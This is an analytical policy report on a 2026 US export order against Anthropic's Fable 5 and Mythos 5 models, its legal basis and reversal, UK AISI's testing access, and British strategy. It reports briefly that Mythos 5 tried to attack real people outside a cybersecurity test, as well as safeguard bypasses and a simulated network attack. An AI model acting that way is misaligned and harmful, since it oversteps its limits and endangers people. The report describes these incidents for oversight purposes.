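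S&P Global (2026) called the 30 June decision a partial reversal, but Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him in full. The discrepancy probably arose because Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July but brought Mythos 5 back only for the approved US organisations. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad.

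| User and model | 12 to 25 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| British customer, Fable 5 | No access | No access | Access |
| American customer at home, Fable 5 | No access, though the order did not require this | No access, though the order did not require this | Access |
| Approved US organisation, Mythos 5 | No access | Access allowed | Access |
| Foreign Glasswing partner, Mythos 5 | No access | No access | No licence needed, but access still under discussion |

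In the 30 June letter on the withdrawal, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer, lists the same three commitments. According to Anthropic, it also offered officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, help from its technical staff during testing, and computing power for government research.

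Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable, and reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic no longer needs a licence, so its promises are not licence conditions. Commerce cannot punish a breach by revoking a licence, but it could send another letter. On 26 June Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved organisations.

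### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other provision, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both apply only if the company exports, re-exports or transfers something the law controls.

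When someone in Leeds asks Fable a question, the model processes it in a data centre and sends back text. The user never receives the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic therefore releases nothing that the EAR control. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access alone is not enough.

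BIS's earlier opinions on remote computing support the same conclusion. Mayer Brown counted three, all still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Even the 2025 control on model weights did not restrict remote use in most countries.

Commerce would probably reply that selling a model's answers comes close to handing over the model if a rival can use those answers to rebuild much of the model's ability. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models.

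Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is imperfect because a well-funded laboratory may find distillation easier than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes a very large number of prompts, and the order applied from the first prompt.

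Rozenshtein offers a better argument for Commerce. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable explained how to build a hacking tool, the answer might itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it to the user. This argument is plausible because the American control list already covers some know-how for developing "intrusion software".

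This argument covers only some answers. A summary of a tenancy agreement contains no controlled technology, so Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, on the ground that Fable's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The factual dispute between the two sides was whether the safeguards could do this. Lutnick also did not specify any type of answer, or any controlled item that the models might help someone build.

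A worldwide ban also goes well beyond the provision on military intelligence. BIS normally sends "is informed" letters about particular foreign buyers, often Chinese companies seeking chips or chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown thought concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but knew of no precedent for applying the provision to every foreigner. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a British customer. This concern is reasonable for Fable, which anyone can sign up for, but weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners.

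The order's legal basis was strongest where it applied to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the model itself and showing them to a foreigner in the United States can count as a deemed export. Applying the order to these employees may also have done the most practical harm because, as Rozenshtein points out, it could have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

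Anthropic could also have made a weaker argument, that Fable was published software, which the EAR exempt. Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable's wide distribution might qualify. But Anthropic only let people use Fable and didn't give them copies. It would be awkward for the company to argue both that users never receive the model and that it has published the model to them.

Congress may still resolve the question through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have the power. The bill is only moderate evidence of this, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already claim. The administration also avoided declaring remote access an export in its November rule on rented chips, which also suggests that Commerce lacked the power.

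On balance, Commerce had a plausible case for controlling the weights but a weak one for stopping ordinary customers abroad from querying the models. A more orthodox option was 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list where BIS can place newly identified items. Mayer Brown suggested using it to publish technical criteria for the models that worried the government. The Defense and State departments would have had to agree, and every developer could have read the criteria.

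### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had employees in Canada, so restoring service only to Americans would not have fully solved its problem.

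MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the separate law on emergency economic powers protects from government control. The Export Control Reform Act excludes the usual statutory grounds for challenging a federal agency in court, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce went beyond what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution. This is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably.

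Legion dropped the suit after Commerce withdrew the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers on 31 July. The case ended without a ruling on whether answering a prompt is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim about another model.

### No interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to require a company to get a licence.

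The distinction matters to allies because their objections would normally enter a licensing decision through the State Department, which had no formal role in imposing the requirement on Britain. Officials may still have talked informally, and Kessler's answer does not rule out a call to London, but the procedure did not require one.

His answer also raises a question about one of the order's legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls, including by letter to a single company, on technology that an interagency process has identified as emerging or foundational. A challenger could ask when that process identified models like Fable. Commerce might reply that it listed AI as a candidate in 2018, when it first asked the public which emerging technologies to control.

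Kessler denied that the order had been "based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted senior officials. He attributed it to the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked who had made that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers who tested both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards strong but still saw too much risk in a particular weakness, though outsiders cannot tell without its assessment.

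Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Some Republicans were also uneasy. Kessler told them he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### What Britain asked for

British customers lost Fable three days after its release. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had already built the model into their work. Few could have come to depend on it in that time, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, was more concerned about the longer term. He said the ban had direct implications for defence, because the armed forces now use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

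The Telegraph reported that Sir Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. An unnamed source close to President Trump told the newspaper there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. A British government spokesperson denied that Starmer had sought one, and ministers told the House of Lords that they were in touch with Washington.

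These accounts do not necessarily conflict. British officials could have raised the matter without a request from the prime minister, or could have asked Washington to lift the order for everyone. The "zero chance" remark is weaker evidence than the headlines implied, because it came from an anonymous associate of the president rather than an official replying to Britain. It is reasonably clear that the two governments discussed the order and that Britain got no separate treatment. It remains uncertain whether Britain formally asked for an exemption and was refused.

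Britain had little to bargain with during those few days. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order did not exempt it. In earlier cases, such as quantum technology, an ally could get an exemption by adopting the same control. Commerce had published no such condition for this order, and a matching British control would have restricted Anthropic's customers further instead of restoring their access.

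### The EU and the G7 talks on trusted partners

The EU had even more reason to feel aggrieved. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order took that access away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could not guarantee that the US government would let it provide the access it had offered. The order also covered Singapore, which had signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains six months earlier.

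Some European commentators described the order as a "kill switch" that Washington could use against its allies. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He argues that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. The order's worldwide scope supports his reading, as does the lack of any demand for concessions from European governments. Still, a British or French hospital loses its software whatever the motive, and the US government now knows how quickly that can happen.

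The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Évian in France a few days after the order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other heads of AI companies joined them for a working lunch on 17 June. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when essential services depend on one supplier.

Governments at the summit also tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. In the American documents of that month, trusted partners were organisations that would receive a model early, but the G7 talks concerned access for particular countries. Such a scheme might have given Britain a status similar to the one it had under the AI Diffusion Rule, but covering the use of models as well as chips and weights. It would also have excluded other countries, and Chatham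 House warned that it would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without.

The summit did not lead to quick special treatment for G7 members. Lutnick issued his list of approved Mythos users nine days after the lunch, and the organisations on it were American. Britain, France and Canada regained Fable on 1 July, the same day as every other country where Anthropic offers it.

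### What moved Washington

Lutnick cited changes in the risk as his reason. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress with the government and that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved users. On 30 June he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models and to two weeks of close work with the company. Anthropic's new classifier and its promises fit this explanation. The explanation also let the administration lift the order without admitting that it had overreacted.

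Domestic pressure probably helped. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to drop the order, arguing that it stopped them from finding and fixing flaws. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Legion sued three days before the order was first relaxed, but talks had by then been under way for more than a week, so the lawsuit is unlikely to have been decisive.

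There is no public evidence that any ally changed the decision. Lutnick's published statements do not mention one. American organisations regained access first and no country received an exemption, which also suggests that allies did not change the decision. People familiar with the administration had correctly told The Next Web to expect a worldwide reversal rather than a special deal for any country. Allied complaints may have added to the sense that the order was damaging, but the actions of Anthropic, its American customers and the Commerce Department are enough to explain the outcome.

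British users may have benefited from Anthropic's inability to check nationality. Because the company had to cut off Americans too, every American business that wanted Fable back was in effect also lobbying for British access. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreigners from Americans on 12 June, the order would have caused much less trouble in the United States and might have lasted longer. AI companies have good reasons to verify customers' identities, such as preventing cyberattacks, but doing so would also make it easier for Washington to cut off only foreigners.

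### Voluntary testing and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It directed officials to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, before lobbying shortened the period. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, the government would see the model before these partners and would use a classified threshold to decide which models the process covered.

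The order rules out using this part to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order still provides for a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

OpenAI was the next company to come under government review. On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the Mythos restrictions, it announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company said it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not "become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

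On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited release. British customers also had to wait, although OpenAI had received no export order and there was no published decision for Britain to object to.

### A licensing system in practice

Several American commentators concluded that the country now had a licensing system for advanced AI, whatever the executive order called it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued this as early as 26 June. Adam Conner made the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress. He returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare.

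Conner accepts that no single step created such a system, and argues from how the steps worked together. The government asked developers to submit models voluntarily, showed with Anthropic what it could do to a company, and two weeks later asked OpenAI to limit a release. OpenAI agreed, then launched the model widely once officials approved. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

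However, OpenAI could legally have refused. The order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and its legal basis was doubtful enough that a company with time and money might have beaten it in court. A separate Lawfare article offers another explanation for why developers cooperate, arguing that the government's purchasing power puts pressure on them because they want federal contracts. If so, the president can sincerely deny imposing a licensing requirement while developers still feel they have little choice.

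In the GPT-5.6 case the process did work like a licence, since OpenAI waited for permission and then released the model. But it was worse for the company than an ordinary export licence. An exporter that applies to BIS has a timetable, a right to reasons if officials intend to refuse, and an appeal. OpenAI had none of these in any published form. The two cases in one month give any company planning a release a strong reason to ask first, though they are too few to show that every developer will now wait for approval.

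The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed as an open question whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could be allowed to sell a finished model in Britain but not to show it to British officials before release.

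## Model testing, British hardware and the search for influence

In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to show new models to testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had examined them. It reportedly dropped the request in October. AISI's expertise is probably the most useful thing Britain can offer Washington and the American AI companies. The British government is also putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and chips, in the hope that Britain will own technology other countries need.

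### What AISI offers

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

AI companies voluntarily give AISI their models before release; no British law requires them to. The company gets a skilled search for weaknesses before criminals or hostile states can find them, and the government gets time to warn hospitals, banks and other likely targets.

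AISI's best-known result came in April 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview, the original version of Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An attacker can try again, so the model poses a greater risk than the 30 per cent success rate suggests. If each attempt is independent, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). However, ten attempts are a small sample, and a real network may have staff who notice the attack.

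AISI also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before Anthropic released them in June. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate. One peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the tests but did not respond to the peer's claims. She said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies on how to protect themselves.

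If the peer was right, Britain knew of weaknesses before the launch and could only give advice. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to both models, relying on a similar finding from Amazon.

### The models withheld in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access, the *Financial Times* reported. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had access. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

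| Model | Release in 2026 | Early access for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April | Yes |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | The White House asked the companies to wait |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear |

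AISI could still use Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on the same day as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. But Fable's safeguards block many requests about cyberattacks and biology, the subjects a security institute most needs to test. Anthropic had not ended outside testing, as the same document reports tests by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

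Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left AISI out. There is no public sign that it needed an export licence to give the institute Mythos 5.1, and the Commerce Department had withdrawn the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 30 June. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that, at launch, Anthropic said only US organisations could use the new model for now and that it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to include others.

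A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold back new models from AISI. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the three models the companies had launched two days earlier. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

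If that policy already existed on 1 September, it would explain the omission of Mythos 5.1. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had earlier reported a similar practice, in which developers needed the government to approve the partners who would receive their strongest models. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are harder to explain. American officials may have finished their own review of that model first, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official claimed. A White House request is still the most probable reason for Anthropic's decision, but the company has not confirmed it.

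The official reason for the request was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. That makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because each organisation with access adds a risk of leaks. But Britain also needs time to repair its systems, and AISI might find dangers that American testers miss. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

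### The reversal in October

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American companies could again give AISI their models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, gave no reason for the change. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) considered the reversal a big win for Britain. However, it only allowed companies to share their models, and they could still decline.

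It is unclear whether AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November. METR certainly had early access, since METR (2026) dated its observations on the model 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release and 18 days before the reported reversal. At the release, Anthropic invited organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through its recently expanded verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A British organisation accepted into one of these programmes could use a finished model, but AISI has to see the model sooner to give early warnings.

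### How much influence testing brings

AISI's expertise gives companies and American officials a reason to cooperate with Britain, but the institute could gain little by withholding it. If AISI refused to test a model, the developer could release it anyway and rely on METR or CAISI. The American government has also expanded its own testing. In May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI also needs American models for its most important work.

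Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, concluded that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that tests American models early could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal is some evidence against a view that bleak. It also shows how much AISI's work depends on the White House, which can apparently stop and restart that work within weeks without changing any law.

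AISI's record might give American officials another reason for caution. In July, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found similar behaviour in models from other companies. The report is a good example of what AISI contributes, since the institute used it to warn every developer about a problem that a company might have preferred to handle quietly. The incident also shows that testing carries risks. The American official who defended the September request did not mention the incident.

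Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thinks governments should make independent testing compulsory. He wrote that an institute that depends on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". Britain could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it there, which would give AISI real power over companies that want British customers. The requirement would give Britain much less power over the White House, because if American officials told a company to wait, British law could delay the model's release in Britain but could not get it to AISI any sooner. In June, when peers called for a power to delay or block dangerous models, the minister said the government would keep relying on the regulators for each sector.

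### Owning what others need

In the same debate, the minister said that sovereignty meant more than controlling AI models, and that Britain should build "leverage over key parts of the value chain". A country that makes an indispensable product is harder to cut off, because it can withhold that product in return. The Netherlands has some of this leverage through ASML's lithography machines.

The government has committed £500 million to a sovereign AI fund, which invests in British AI companies, and £1.1 billion to an AI hardware plan. The hardware plan includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. According to the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), the unit that runs the fund works like a venture capital firm. Its investments include Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI laboratory, and Cosine, which makes AI that writes code. It has also invested in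 Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design drugs and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

The chip purchases address a long-standing complaint. Bennett School (2025) argued that British AI companies lack large early customers, so they struggle to earn revenue and prove their products in use. Public services buy from established technology companies, and British research ends up building foreign businesses' capabilities. A government order would give a new chip company income and a working installation to show other buyers. Britain is also spending £50 million on a laboratory where start-ups can demonstrate their hardware, according to *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026).

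The government wants British companies to win 5 per cent of the global chip market, or about £37 billion in revenue. The hardware plan is worth about 3 per cent of that sum, so success would depend mostly on private investment. A 5 per cent share would bring jobs and tax revenue, but not necessarily leverage. ASML's revenue in 2025 was about €33 billion, less than the British target, yet every advanced chip factory needs its machines. Britain could reach its target by selling products that customers can easily replace, and losing access to those products would do the United States little harm.

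### What British companies make, and who owns them

The best-known British AI and chip companies make valuable products, but foreign companies own or control most of them:

| Company | Main product | Owner or controlling shareholder | Alternatives for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Processor designs | SoftBank, Japan | Intel or AMD processors, or the open RISC-V standard, often after expensive redesign |
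| Graphcore | AI processors | SoftBank, Japan | Nvidia and AMD |
| Alphawave | High-speed links between chips | Qualcomm, United States | Broadcom and Marvell |
| Edwards | Vacuum pumps for chip factories | Atlas Copco, Sweden | Ebara in Japan |
| Google DeepMind | AI models | Alphabet, United States | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Arm comes closest to being indispensable, although its design work in Texas also gives the United States a hold over it.

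Britain can control what foreign-owned companies export from the country. Alphawave's engineers in Britain need a British licence to send a controlled design abroad, even though Qualcomm owns the company. Ownership matters more over time, because an owner can move future projects and the people working on them to another country. British ministers also can't rely as much on a foreign-owned company to cooperate in a dispute with its owner's government.

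Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers would find it difficult to justify blocking such British companies from selling processor designs to American companies until Washington shared its AI models. This would also hurt the British companies, which depend heavily on American customers.

The government therefore places more hope in new companies. Fractile, a British start-up, is designing chips to run AI models faster and more cheaply than Nvidia's. If a British chip became much better than its competitors, American AI companies would have a strong reason to want good relations with Britain. A British chip would also reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia. But the American foreign direct product rule would probably cover a sufficiently powerful chip, so Washington could still restrict which other countries bought it.

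A successful company would also attract takeover bids, as Alphawave did. Ministers can block a foreign takeover on security grounds, but investors who expect a veto may put less money into British start-ups. Government orders may persuade some founders to stay independent for longer. The theory is reasonable as a plan for the 2030s, but it gives Britain little leverage in a dispute with Washington now.

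### Closer alignment with Washington

Britain could instead try to become such a reliable partner that Washington has no reason to exclude it. Alys Key's article *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, in the British magazine the *New Statesman*, describes the report *Europe 2031*, in which European researchers and investors imagine the United States ranking countries for access to AI. They put Britain in the top group because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Key also quotes one contributor to the report as saying that even some opponents of Brexit privately welcome Britain's freedom to make its own deals with Washington.

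Britain has benefited before from aligning its export controls with America's. It qualified for the American exemption on quantum technology by adopting matching controls, and for the AUKUS arms exemption by having a comparable licensing system. It could now let American officials test AI models first and share its own test results with CAISI through classified channels. It could also stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced chips in British data centres. These measures would address American security concerns and cost Britain little beyond some lost business for its data centres.

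But the June order against Anthropic's models covered Britain even though it was already a close ally. Washington has not published conditions a country can meet to protect its access to models, so Britain could make concessions without knowing what it would get in return. It might also face demands unrelated to security, as it did in the trade talks that led Washington to suspend the Technology Prosperity Deal. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it changed its rules on online speech.

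Key compares Britain's dependence on American AI with its dependence on American support for its Trident nuclear missiles. Trident rests on a formal agreement between the two governments that dates from 1963, but Britain has no comparable agreement on AI models. Alignment with the United States would be worth much more to Britain if it led to such an agreement.

### A British model

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the Lords in June that Washington would restrict its models again. He said the institute had argued for months that Britain should train its own model, for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The institute would lead a team from universities and British companies, and could use data from the BBC and the Met Office, the national weather service. He also warned against relying on free Chinese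 models. The minister promised a written reply to the proposal, but said the government was supporting British AI through its fund.

The cost estimate is plausible for a single training run. If a team used all 5,448 chips in the Isambard-AI supercomputer for three months at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would perform:

5,448 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

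At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $24 million. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a British team could afford a noticeable fraction of the computing power behind some leading models. But this comparison overstates what the team could achieve, because Anthropic's models do so well with that much computation thanks to better methods its researchers have developed, many of them secret. A British team would have to find its own methods, and the failed experiments could cost more than the final run.

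A British model would therefore probably be much weaker than the best American ones. It could summarise medical notes or help with paperwork, but it could not replace Mythos in finding software flaws before an attacker does. In June, British users lost access only to the newest models, and Anthropic's older ones still worked. A national model would be most useful if the US government cut off the older ones as well.

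Even then, Britain would have a cheaper fallback. It could keep copies of models whose weights American or European developers had already published, which the US government could not delete, and adapt them for public services. Training a national model would still give Britain experience and a system whose data it understood, and would protect it if foreign developers stopped publishing good models. Those are sensible reasons to spend tens of millions of pounds, but a national model would not give Britain much influence over American policy.

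### Joint action by middle powers

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said that AISI's evaluation of Mythos had made many countries keen to learn from it. *Europe 2031* goes further, describing a coalition that includes Britain as the only plausible way for such countries to keep their access to advanced AI.

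Britain would have much more leverage alongside the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea than it has alone. The Netherlands has ASML, Japan has several important makers of chip equipment, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Britain could contribute AISI's testing and its chip designers. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends specialising in part of the supply chain as one of four approaches open to middle powers. Countries that specialise in this way could in principle agree to respond together if Washington cut off any one of them.

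But the countries with the most leverage have little reason to risk it for Britain. If the Netherlands threatened to withhold lithography machines, it would endanger its most valuable company, and it already needs its influence in Washington to fight the MATCH Act. Each country can also hope for a better deal by negotiating alone. In September, just after AISI missed out on Mythos 5.1, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 following months of separate talks.

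Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, judged in March that the political economy of AI made international coordination "close to impossible" and that middle powers were struggling with a widening gap in capability. It advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might make cooperation possible. The June order was a small crisis of this kind, yet later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, a move France had at first opposed. Brookings, a Washington think tank, concludes that countries fall back on American-led arrangements when they have not built their own.

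Narrower cooperation looks more achievable. Middle powers could agree on common tests, share the results and train one another's experts without threatening to withhold anything. AISI has the standing to lead that work. But its partners would still need early access to American models, and requests from a large group of foreign governments could increase the suspicion in Washington that McBride describes.
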